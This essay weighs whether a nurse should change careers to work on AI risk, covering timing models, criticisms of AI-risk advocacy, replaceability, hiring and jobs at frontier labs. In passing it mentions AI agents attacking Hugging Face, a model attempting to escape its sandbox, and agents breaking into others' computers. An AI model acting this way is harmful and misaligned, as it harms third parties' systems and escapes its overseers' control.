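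Suppose the nurse can either start useful work now or spend the next five years training. Let q be the chance that the decisive period, when work on AI risk matters most, falls within those five years. If it does, working now is worth 1 and training is worth nothing, because she hasn't finished. If it doesn't, the work she does now keeps 30% of its value, while training doubles the value of what she does later. Then

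- acting now is worth q + 0.3(1 − q)
- training first is worth 2(1 − q)

Acting is worth more than training only if q is above about 63%. At Ord's one in five, training is worth 1.6 and acting 0.44. If q were 80%, acting would be worth 0.86 and training 0.4. The assumption that early work keeps 30% of its value is a guess, but it hardly affects the threshold, which would rise only to 66% if early work kept a tenth of its value.

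The comparison slightly undervalues acting now because it assumes that the nurse spends five years on AI risk and then stops, when she could continue at her untrained level. If the decisive period comes late, that later work adds 1 to the value of acting now, and the threshold falls to 41%. The table shows both versions of the comparison for people who gain different amounts from training.

| Effect of training on the value of later work | Acting wins if q is above (she stops after five years) | Acting wins if q is above (she continues) |
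|---|---|---|
| Ten times as valuable | 91% | 90% |
| Twice as valuable | 63% | 41% |
| 20% more valuable | 47% | always |

The bottom row is for someone already skilled. If she intends to stay in the field, more training isn't worth five years of her time at any value of q, because the work she would give up keeps 30% of its value and the training adds only 20%.

Training can take less than five years. Todd says that a year of training that raises a person's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost time in four or five years, so it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too optimistic. Over five years, she would train for one and work for four at 1.2 times her original productivity, which produces the equivalent of 4.8 years of work instead of 5. She would break even after six years, including the year of training, and after ten she would be ahead by 10.8 to 10.

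The top row fits Todd's graduate if q is the chance that the decisive period comes within ten years, which is about how long it takes to rise through government. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 76% chance of transformative AI by January 2037. That is below both thresholds in the row, so even on that forecast the graduate should choose government if the tenfold gain is certain. But most people who join a government never get near the top. If one in five becomes ten times as effective and the others gain nothing, the average gain is 2.8 times and the thresholds fall to 71% and 60%. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo should then act now, while someone who agrees with Ord should still train.

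If the field triples in size while the nurse trains, as it nearly did between 2022 and 2025, logarithmic returns would cut the value of each person's later work to a third. Her work after training would then be worth two thirds of an untrained person's work today, and the 63% threshold would fall to 27%. Ord thinks that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

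Toby Ord thinks people who work on AI risk pay too little attention to slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so he estimates it has a one-in-five chance of coming too late and therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he says a five-year project might lose half its value to this risk and still be the best choice, if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. He doesn't think each person has to prepare for every possible AGI date, since some can work on next year's dangers while others build institutions for the 2030s.

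Which row of the table best fits the nurse depends on the work. She would be a beginner at testing AI models and might need years of training to be useful. She already knows how a ward copes with an outbreak, so for pandemic preparedness she is closer to the bottom row and could probably start soon.

### Whether a switch can be undone

80,000 Hours gives another reason to switch soon. If AGI arrives within five years, a person who switched will have been able to help. If it doesn't, she will still have time to return to her previous path, and she will have learned about an important technology. On this view, a mistaken switch does little harm, but a person who waits too long loses the chance to help.

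Todd is more cautious in his 2026 interview, saying that such a person has "probably" not burned too many bridges, depending on what she has been doing. Neither he nor 80,000 Hours offers evidence of how easily people return, which must vary a great deal between jobs. A programmer who spends five years testing AI models may come back more employable than before. A nurse who stops practising for five years may have to retrain before returning, and she would be five years behind her colleagues in seniority. A scientist who gives up a permanent university post may never get another.

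The person loses time by returning only if AGI is late, when she also has the most ordinary working life left to regain. Suppose returning would set the nurse back by the equivalent of two years' work. The expected loss is then 0.4 years if q is 80% and 1.6 years if q is 20%. The claim that a switch is easy to reverse therefore matters most to people who doubt that AGI is close, so they should check it most carefully.

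The difficulty of returning doesn't settle the matter, though. Ord warns against choosing the option a person would regret least. Someone who spends five years preparing for a danger that doesn't come may feel foolish, even if her decision was good given what she knew. But the comparison has to include how hard it would be to return, and the nurse can get a rough idea of that before she decides. She could ask whether her hospital would hold her job for a year and what she would have to do to keep her registration.

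## Ways in which attention to AI risk can do harm

All the calculations so far assume that the nurse's work on AI risk does some good. That work might achieve nothing, or make a catastrophe more likely. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance, and so whether its value is positive or negative.

In the middle case of the worked example, ten untrained hours a week for five years saved about 22 expected lives. If there is a one-in-four chance that those hours instead do an equal amount of harm, their expected value falls to 0.75 × 22 − 0.25 × 22, or 11 lives. Few people think mosquito nets might make malaria worse, so the estimate for working extra shifts and buying nets stays at about 18.

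A tiny harm could also cancel her contribution. Her 2,500 hours, at a tenth of a full-time worker's output, amount to an eighth of a working year. If her efforts brought AGI forward by 13 minutes, 5,000 full-time workers would each have 13 minutes less to prepare, which also adds up to an eighth of a year. But nobody can foresee effects that small, and she can ignore them because she has no reason to think she is more likely to speed up AGI by 13 minutes than to delay it by as much. She should worry about harms that someone can explain, and critics of the attention to AI risk have explained several.

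### Drawing attention away from present harms

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes how this could happen. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by almost endless future generations, the result is larger than any present harm. Discrimination by algorithms and the working conditions of people who train AI then always come second. This is a fair criticism of the 11.5 billion lives in the worked example. It is much weaker against estimates that count only people alive today, some of which were small enough for other causes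 to compete.

Loi and colleagues also cite funding and political access. Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about extinction had access to a powerful office, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

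On the day in May 2023 when AI scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made an earlier version of the complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that company heads who thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should have shut down their data centres at once. They concluded that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take an unforeseeable scientific advance. They added that people could already do something about inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies.

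The July attack on Hugging Face makes loss of control look less remote than it did in 2023. Lazar and colleagues also argued that institutions that dealt with existing harms would be better prepared for new ones, and that argument has held up well. A regulator that had, for whatever reason, made AI companies follow basic precautions might have prevented the attack.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read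 about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later two experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
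| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and after they corrected for false positives, only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

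The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction in the table. It was not quite statistically significant, and the June study found a small rise. The p-value for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue, though it grants that people do sometimes use one worry to dismiss another. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read five headlines once, and they could rate every danger highly. The ratings also measured worry rather than salience, and the two can differ enormously, as AI's results in different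 polls show.

Legislators and funders do have to choose, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. The little evidence on how they choose is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, when extinction was often in the news, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks were about catastrophe. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Nobody knows whether the second grant would have been larger if newspapers had written less about extinction.

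### Recruiting people to build AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AGI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create two of the companies he was worried about.

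Altman's post may not have been neutral. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces it, treats it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had recently come close to accusing Altman and his peers of dooming humanity. Altman witnessed the founding of OpenAI first-hand, but he didn't found DeepMind.

Other sources support part of what he said about DeepMind. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce its founders to their first funder. Salon (2024) reports that another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who fears that the race to AGI could lead to extinction. But investors had motives besides fear. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* explains that Peter Thiel put money into DeepMind in 2010 partly because AGI was an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he had decided it was too expensive and too mainstream, and he invested no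 more.

Altman's later recollections also suggest that ambition played a large part. He said that pursuing AGI in OpenAI's early days could have ruined a person's career (Fortune, 2025). In a talk, he recalled that 99% of people thought OpenAI was crazy to try, while the other 1% were excited by the idea (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Many of that 1% might have joined a company like OpenAI even if nobody had warned them about AGI.

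It is even harder to say how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the warnings. In a LessWrong post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace suggest a "quite large" effect. They say that ideas about AI risk played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a world without these companies would probably be better, though they are unsure of this. Tyler Cowen, the economist who quotes them, agrees that the influence was remarkable but sees it more favourably.

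Many of the people who now work on AI risk do so because of the warnings. Suppose, as before, that the ratio of safety researchers to developers is what matters, and that it is one to ten. A warning then does harm on balance only if it recruits more than ten developers for each safety researcher. This comparison works badly for the early years, when a single recruit could found a company that went on to employ thousands. It also doesn't address who would have built AGI if DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, or whether they would have cared more or less about safety.

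Whatever happened then, a warning is much less likely to have that effect now. AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, and anyone who might want to build AGI has already heard of it, so the nurse won't prompt someone to start another AI company by talking to her colleagues. Telling a government that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world is riskier, because a government that believes this has a reason to hurry.

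Language models learn from what people write, and *evalu's Shortform*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, suggests that decades of writing about AI risk may have taught them to associate AI safety with hostility between AI and humanity. If so, the harm comes from published text, and private conversations don't add to it.

### Careers that depend on the danger

A person who has spent ten years working on AI risk has a lot to lose if the danger turns out to be small. The blogger Alexey Guzey bases an argument on this in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*. He borrows a remark from the writer Patrick McKenzie that people who want a problem solved should make it someone's project, and people who don't should make it someone's job. A department that exists to fight a problem will report every year that it has made progress, but also that the problem has grown and it needs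 more staff.

Guzey asks what would happen to Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out not to be an existential danger, and suggests that people believe what they have to believe. He also claims that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world, though he admits this part of his case is "almost metaphysical".

People who work on AI risk for a living have an incentive to believe the danger is real. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. A nurse would be out of work if nobody fell ill, and she still wants her patients to recover. But she finds out fairly soon whether they have. Someone who works to prevent human extinction gets no such feedback, and could believe in a false danger for a whole career.

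Guzey makes an exception for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years. He thinks it would be amazing to work on, because it is a concrete problem and people would deal with it and move on. But some astronomers spend their careers looking for dangerous asteroids. Those who tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 had little to gain from exaggerating the danger, because other astronomers could check its orbit. AI risk has nothing comparable to check, so personal incentives can affect people's estimates more.

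This suggests trusting some of a researcher's claims more than others. If she reports that a model tried to escape its sandbox, and outsiders can repeat the test, her salary hardly matters. It matters more if she says there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. How much it matters also depends on her other options. An engineer who tests AI models could probably find similar work if the danger disappeared, but a famous advocate would lose her reputation as well as her job.

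People paid to build AI fare worse on the same test. Altman was preparing to sell OpenAI's shares to the public when he told TIME that "people are pretty negative on AI", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). If he came to believe that nobody could build AGI safely, he would have to give up the company's main purpose just before the sale. He therefore has a strong incentive to believe that the danger is manageable and that OpenAI is the right company to manage it. He also has an incentive to talk about danger, because it makes the product sound powerful, but that incentive is much weaker.

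A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. In the same interview, Altman admitted that OpenAI had made "some missteps". This admission is better evidence than a promise that OpenAI has now fixed them, though an admission can also help reassure investors. Critics of alarm have interests too. Loi and colleagues, who object that effective altruists and longtermists receive "outsized resources", work for an organisation that wants more attention for other problems.

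While the nurse gives AI risk only her spare hours, she would lose little by deciding that the danger was small, and she would get her evenings back. Changing her mind would be harder if she had given up her hospital job and all her friends were in the field.

### Warnings that backfire

Within weeks of Shumer's viral essay, Chilson and Frazier (2026), both of the Abundance Institute, replied in Fortune with *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*. They agreed that AI can finish long and complex tasks at record speed. They objected mainly to Shumer's comparison with Covid, which they thought was bound to frighten people, though he later said he hadn't meant to. Frightened people become defensive and miss opportunities, and legislators feel pressure to restrict AI.

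Chilson and Frazier think Shumer should have told people what AI can do for them. They give the example of Dartmouth Health, where researchers use AI to sort thousands of patient messages and find the most urgent. They also think he contradicts himself in his essay by complaining that a few people are shaping the future and then explaining that anyone can build an app by describing it. But using a tool is different from deciding which tools exist, so a nurse could build an app for her ward in an afternoon and still have no say in whether OpenAI tests its agents safely.

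Whether pressure on legislators does harm depends on what they do in response, and Chilson and Frazier don't name a bad law that fear has produced. They want more states to copy Montana, which limits interference with people's use of AI. Someone who fears loss of control might welcome the pressure if it led to rules for monitoring AI agents. Their reply is more convincing on Shumer's use of fear, because he alarmed his readers without giving them anything to do that would make a catastrophe less likely.

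Warnings can also serve the companies they are about. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement were asking for rules that would strengthen their own position. The Wire Science adds that it costs a company far less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm its products are already doing. This criticism doesn't fit 2026 as well, because the fear of losing control had started to hold at least one company back. ThePrint reported in August that OpenAI was having to slow down and fix problems exposed by its race to build more powerful AI. Readers can guard against being used by asking what a company wants people to do about the danger it describes. Outside inspections would constrain the company itself, while rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow might mostly hurt its competitors.

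Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it hasn't led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They find that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people see immediate harms as more likely.

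But raising concern about AI does not always reduce the risk of catastrophe. A person who hears about job losses may ask for better unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to keep AI agents under control. And if the nurse talks about jobs because she is secretly worried about extinction, her colleagues may feel tricked when they find out. She would do better to raise only those nearer-term harms that she also cares about.

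Failed predictions damage credibility, and even a sensible warning can look like a failed prediction. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, there is a 95% chance that none will happen, and anyone who said one was coming will look foolish. A correct warning of extinction would not restore credibility, because nobody would survive. As with the sepsis tool, too many false alarms also make real ones easy to miss. Giving a probability reduces the problem, because "one chance in twenty" will still have been reasonable if the disaster never comes. Giving a confident date makes it worse, as Vinge's 1993 prediction did.

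Warnings might also turn AI risk into a partisan issue. Democrats already worry more than Republicans, but a poll taken at one moment can't show whether warnings caused the gap. Since a quarter of Republicans also see a high risk of extinction, a speaker who presents AI risk as one party's concern would lose existing support.

### The size of the audience and the content of the message

Concern about extinction can displace other concerns about AI, depending partly on how many people raise it and what they ask for. If thousands of people ring a senator's office about extinction, the staff have less time for callers who missed out on a job because of biased hiring software. But a law that made companies investigate and report serious failures of their AI could help with both problems, so callers with different worries could support it.

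The danger of speeding up AI development was greatest when the audience for AI risk was small, because one convinced investor or founder could change the whole field. Another million listeners would now add few developers, though a message about winning a race could still do harm if it reached an official with the power to act on it. The problem Guzey describes grows with the number of people whose income and standing depend on AI risk. A large audience of people with other jobs hardly adds to that problem, and might help correct it by asking for evidence.

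The harm from bad persuasion depends almost entirely on what people say, and it grows with the audience. The nurse can therefore read about AI risk with little harm beyond the time it takes, but she should take some care when she talks about it. If she tells her colleagues that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she claims more than she knows and gives them nothing to do. She could instead say that she thinks there is perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster. She could add that companies should have to report it when their AI agents break into someone else's computers, a rule her colleagues could support even if they disagree with her estimate.

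## When changing jobs to work on AI risk makes sense

While the nurse keeps her hospital job, she can stop spending time on AI risk whenever she likes. A job in the field would increase that time from 500 hours a year to about 2,000. It would probably also make each hour more useful, because she would have colleagues who knew the subject and work that needed doing. But she could lose a secure income, her seniority and whatever good she does on the ward.

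### The argument and its exceptions

In a piece published by 80,000 Hours, Todd argues for working on AI risk because of the danger, the short time left and the small size of the field. He adds that jobs in the field have become easier to find. A couple of years earlier there were few clearly defined posts, but now there are hundreds of vacancies, along with courses and fellowships that prepare people for them. He concludes that if a person can find a role that fits them and reduces these risks, taking it is probably the best thing they can do in expectation.

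He makes exceptions for people who can't make a large career change now, people who would be far better at a job on another problem, and people who doubt the arguments or think it is too hard to know what helps. He suggests that people who can't change careers yet could donate, spread clear thinking about AI, or prepare to switch later.

These exceptions apply to many people. The nurse has two children and may not be able to live on a trainee's income. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate and thinks extra workers would barely reduce the risk has good reason to doubt the argument, because on those assumptions an AI worker does about as much good as a malaria donor. Todd still wants almost everyone looking for an impactful career to consider AI risk seriously, but considering it takes an evening or two.

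Siméon Campos goes further and argues that longtermists, who think most of what matters morally lies in the far future, should work on AI or on something that influences how it develops if they put doing good first. He thinks AI will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad for that future, so it is hard for anyone's work to be neutral about it. He doesn't consider lack of skill much of an excuse, because the jobs he considers useful include coaching researchers and writing realistic fiction about AGI. He thinks even most longtermists trained in biology should move to AI, because he considers it very unlikely that a pandemic would kill everyone.

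The argument is weakest when it moves from AI's importance to which job a particular person should do. One of Campos's readers objected that even if AI matters more than anything else, an expert on nuclear weapons might reduce the total risk more by helping to prevent a nuclear war than by becoming a beginner in AI policy. The claim also gives enormous weight to the far future, which Thorstad's objections make harder to justify. Campos applies it only to people who want to put impact above everything else. He doesn't object to a longtermist staying in her job for her family's sake, as long as she doesn't persuade herself that the job is also the best thing she could do for the world.

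### Fit and the other applicant

In the middle case of the worked example, adding one worker to a field of 5,000 saved 880 expected lives. But taking a job doesn't always add a worker to the field. Suppose the nurse and a public-health graduate apply for the same post in pandemic preparedness. Over five years in the post, the nurse would save 880 expected lives and the graduate would save 800. If the nurse gets the job, she saves 80 more expected lives in it than he would have, and the rest of her counterfactual impact comes from what he does instead.

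| What the graduate does if the nurse gets the job | Gain in the post | Effect of what he does instead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to an unrelated job | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Takes another AI risk post that would have stayed empty | 80 | +500 | 580 |
| Joins an AI company and makes matters worse | 80 | −200 | −120 |
| (He never applied, and the post would have stayed empty) | 880 | – | 880 |

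The nurse also has to subtract what she gives up. If she would otherwise have donated $30,000 for malaria nets over the five years, those donations would have saved 5.5 lives. She should also subtract however much more good she does as a nurse than her replacement would, or all of that good if the hospital can't find a replacement.

The graduate may displace someone too. If his next post would have gone to a third person, that person has to find something else to do, and so on. The chain stops when somebody gives up and leaves the field, or fills a post that would have stayed empty. In the second case, the field has grown by one person.

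When many people apply, the two best applicants are usually close in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations better than the second best, and the best of a hundred is only 0.36 standard deviations better. Employers can't rank people perfectly, so the real difference between the person they choose and the next in line is smaller still, and sometimes they choose the weaker one.

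80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. An offer is some evidence that a person would do the job better than the next candidate, and a larger supply of good candidates means more work gets done. These are fair replies to someone who thinks replaceability reduces their impact to nothing. But replaceability is still worth considering, because the nurse's impact ranges from 80 lives to 880 across the three rows of the table in which she does good. She can ask the employer how many other applicants they would have been happy to hire. If the answer is five, her impact depends heavily on what those five will do. If it is none, her situation is close to the bottom row.

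The better a job suits her, the more she would achieve in it, and usually the fewer other applicants could do it nearly as well. Few people have nursed through an outbreak and also understand how AI might help someone design a pathogen. If she applied for a junior job testing AI models, she would be competing with hundreds of computer scientists, most of whom would be better at it.

### The jobs and what employers lack

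Todd told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the AI risk field needs managers, accountants, lawyers, writers and people in government as well as technical researchers. He thinks anyone who has worked in business may already have some of the skills.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run organisations working on AGI said they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring and found that shortages differ a great deal between kinds of work. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and warns that much of the evidence comes from a few organisations, but the review is more specific than most.

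| Kind of work | Typical tasks | Who is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Testing models, finding ways to control them | Senior researchers, research managers, probably security specialists |
| Policy and government | Drafting rules, advising officials and legislators | People who know both the technology and policy, experienced political operators |
| Operations | Hiring, finance, running programmes | Chiefs of staff, heads of operations |
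| Communications | Press work, writing, explaining the risks | Communicators generally, according to Todd |

Some unglamorous jobs may have the most effect. Zurek points out that hiring a good head of operations can let an organisation take on several more researchers, and that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. Only 30 to 60 people in the world decide on grants for AI safety. They give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and are so busy that good projects go unfunded.

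Karnofsky makes a similar case for computer security in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. If someone steals a powerful AI system, its developer's precautions no longer help. He thinks one more good person in security might do as much good as one more in alignment research. Security is also easier to enter, because thousands of experienced people outside AI can train newcomers.

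Junior research is the route most at risk from AI. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Beginners often accept badly designed AI code that an experienced engineer would notice and tell the AI to fix, and someone has to rewrite it later. A person who spends three years learning to run experiments could therefore find that AI does the job by the time she is ready.

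Policy jobs have different obstacles. Someone who wants to influence American law will probably have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. For a nurse whose children go to school in another city, spending time in Washington may be a bigger obstacle than her lack of technical knowledge.

Her own experience points towards biology and operations. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track on preventing biological catastrophes from AI, and another for people who want to start new projects. Todd says that preparing for engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. Organising staff on a ward is more like building a company than like machine learning, though it still differs from both.

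### How hard it is to get in

Todd recommends a route that takes about three months. The newcomer starts with a short reading list and a course, most often one from BlueDot, which trains people for the field. She then picks a broad kind of work and talks to as many people in it as possible. Todd suggests asking them what someone with her skills could do, and what she should do next to be best placed for a particular job in three months. After that, she applies for many jobs and fellowships at once. If she has time left, she produces something to show employers, such as an essay or a program.

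He claims that someone can often find a job after spending about 100 hours reading and talking to people, because the field was small until recently and few people know it deeply. For the nurse, 100 hours is ten weeks of free time. Several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey similarly said that, outside technical research, a course or fellowship can teach someone enough about AI, provided the person is talented or already has one to three years of relevant experience. So the 100 hours are for learning about AI risk, and they don't replace the years it takes to learn a skill that employers want.

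The odds of getting into a fellowship are poor. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship, 804 reached the last stage and 126 (5.7%) received offers. On the policy and strategy track, 17 of 445 succeeded (under 4%). The initial check for a minimum standard removed only a tenth of the applicants, so hopeless applications don't explain these figures. Zurek's unpublished research suggests that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

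Not every programme is that selective. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, puts the acceptance rate at SPAR, another research programme, at around 18%. SPAR first rejected yeedrag, apparently through a misunderstanding, then accepted the application after two mentors asked what had happened. The same applicant spent 22 hours applying to MATS, reached a work test and got no offer. If every application took 22 hours and had a 5.7% chance of success, getting an offer would take nearly 390 hours on average, though most unsuccessful applicants drop out before they have spent that long.

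Because selection is so noisy, it makes sense to apply more than once. Ten independent applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one offer. Real applications aren't independent, since a weakness such as having no research experience affects all of them. But programmes look for different things, and Zurek thinks many promising people miss out for fairly random reasons.

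A fellowship also may not lead to a job. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If the field grows by 40% a year, as it did on average between 2022 and 2025, a field of 1,100 people would add 440 jobs and a field of 5,000 would add 2,000. There would be at least as many fellows as new jobs, and perhaps five times as many, before counting other applicants.

MATS does much better than this comparison suggests. It reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. But MATS accepts only one applicant in 18, and the people it accepts might have found such jobs anyway. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 former fellows credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé partly just moves one applicant ahead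 of another. A trustworthy reference does help employers choose well, though. Answering the survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to do so.

Employers can receive hundreds of applications for a role and still have nobody to hire. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asks how 80,000 Hours can call for more people when each new role on its job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. The MATS interviews suggest that this happens because organisations have too few senior people to supervise beginners. They therefore hire only those who can work almost alone from the start, and they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

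Experienced people find the move hard too, even though employers want experience. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations. They called it the most complicated career change they had made. Employers also want deep knowledge of AI safety, which someone who has spent 15 years in a hospital has had little chance to acquire.

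Some vacancies attract far less competition. In a discussion called *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, one participant recalled about 500 applications for a round of adviser jobs, but thought that many other useful roles drew few or no applicants from the effective altruism community. People outside that community may well apply for those roles. Still, the nurse would probably do better to look at health agencies and biosecurity firms than to apply to the best-known AI safety groups.

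Todd's 100 hours therefore seem realistic for someone who already has a scarce skill and can find an employer who needs it. For a recent graduate who wants to do research, they are more like the start of a long competition for a job. Todd acknowledges that many of the jobs are very competitive. He advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, perhaps at a start-up or in government, and then try again.

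### Working for the companies that build AI

People disagree most about jobs at the companies building the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours says some of these jobs are among the best in the world for reducing AI risk, while others may be very harmful.

The main argument for joining an AI company is access. Safety researchers there can use its newest models, its computers and its experts, and people who write its safety rules can talk to those who will have to follow them. According to the MATS interviews, people outside the companies can't study how to make a model safer in a real product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Good practice can also spread between companies. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how its precautions would increase with its models' abilities, OpenAI and DeepMind produced similar ones.

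The main argument against joining is that most jobs at these companies help build powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Even safety research can do this. For example, rewarding models for answers people prefer made AI easier to control, but it also made AI more useful and arguably sped up the field.

For a rough estimate of how much this might matter, suppose that 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI and that one more speeds up progress by a ten-thousandth. Each year of that person's work then brings AGI forward by about 53 minutes. If 5,000 people are working on AI risk, they each lose 53 minutes, or about half a year of one person's work in total. On this estimate, an ordinary developer cancels half of what one safety worker achieves. A safety researcher whose results speed up AI half as much as a developer's would still keep three quarters of her impact. The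 harm would be smaller if computing power were in short supply, and larger if she helped build a system that turned out to be dangerous.

*Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* argues that even safety jobs at these labs are a mistake, because no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, one more researcher is unlikely to change that, and legal agreements might stop her from taking an important discovery elsewhere. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* worries that encouraging idealistic researchers to join the companies has weakened universities, which could have criticised the companies independently and advised governments.

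The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a fault it found in its own tests, which outsiders might not have seen before release. But OpenAI also had safety staff in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Sceptics of joining can say that the staff couldn't make the company take basic precautions. Supporters can reply that if known methods would have prevented the attack, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, a few more people insisting on them could have helped a great deal.

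The outside researchers who investigated the July attack did valuable work on these systems without joining the company, but another company might not have invited them. Jacob Coxon's warning, however, would have been much less newsworthy if he hadn't been resigning from Anthropic. Few resignations make the news, so the publicity one might bring isn't a good reason to take a job.

People who join an AI company also risk changing their minds for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can gradually make a danger seem smaller, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used money to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Karnofsky thinks it could be worth speeding up AI a little to help an unusually careful company succeed, but calls the opposing view "a pretty reasonable take". He discloses that his wife is co-founder and president of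 Anthropic, so readers may want to give less weight to his view of the companies' merits than to his warnings.

80,000 Hours argues against taking a harmful job on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. It says that AI companies pay a lot and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of good people, and that a person who believes the work is harmful has a common-sense moral reason not to do it regardless. This seems right. A job aimed directly at safety, with real access and a manager who can delay a release, may well be worth taking. Someone who would sell the product or make the next model more capable needs to be confident that the company is safer than its rivals, and most outsiders have no way of knowing that.

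### What people leave behind

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Guzey complains partly about the other work the world loses when talented people choose this career. He asks how many diseases they would have cured, how much physics and engineering they would have done, and how much great art they would have made. He thinks that thought experiments frightened them at school or college, and that they are now stuck.

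He gives no estimate, and for most people the loss is probably small. Millions work on established problems such as cancer and climate change. If returns are logarithmic and two problems are equally important and tractable, moving one person from a field of a million to a field of 5,000 adds 200 times as much to the smaller field as it takes from the larger. If a biologist leaves cancer research, another laboratory will probably make her discovery a few years later.

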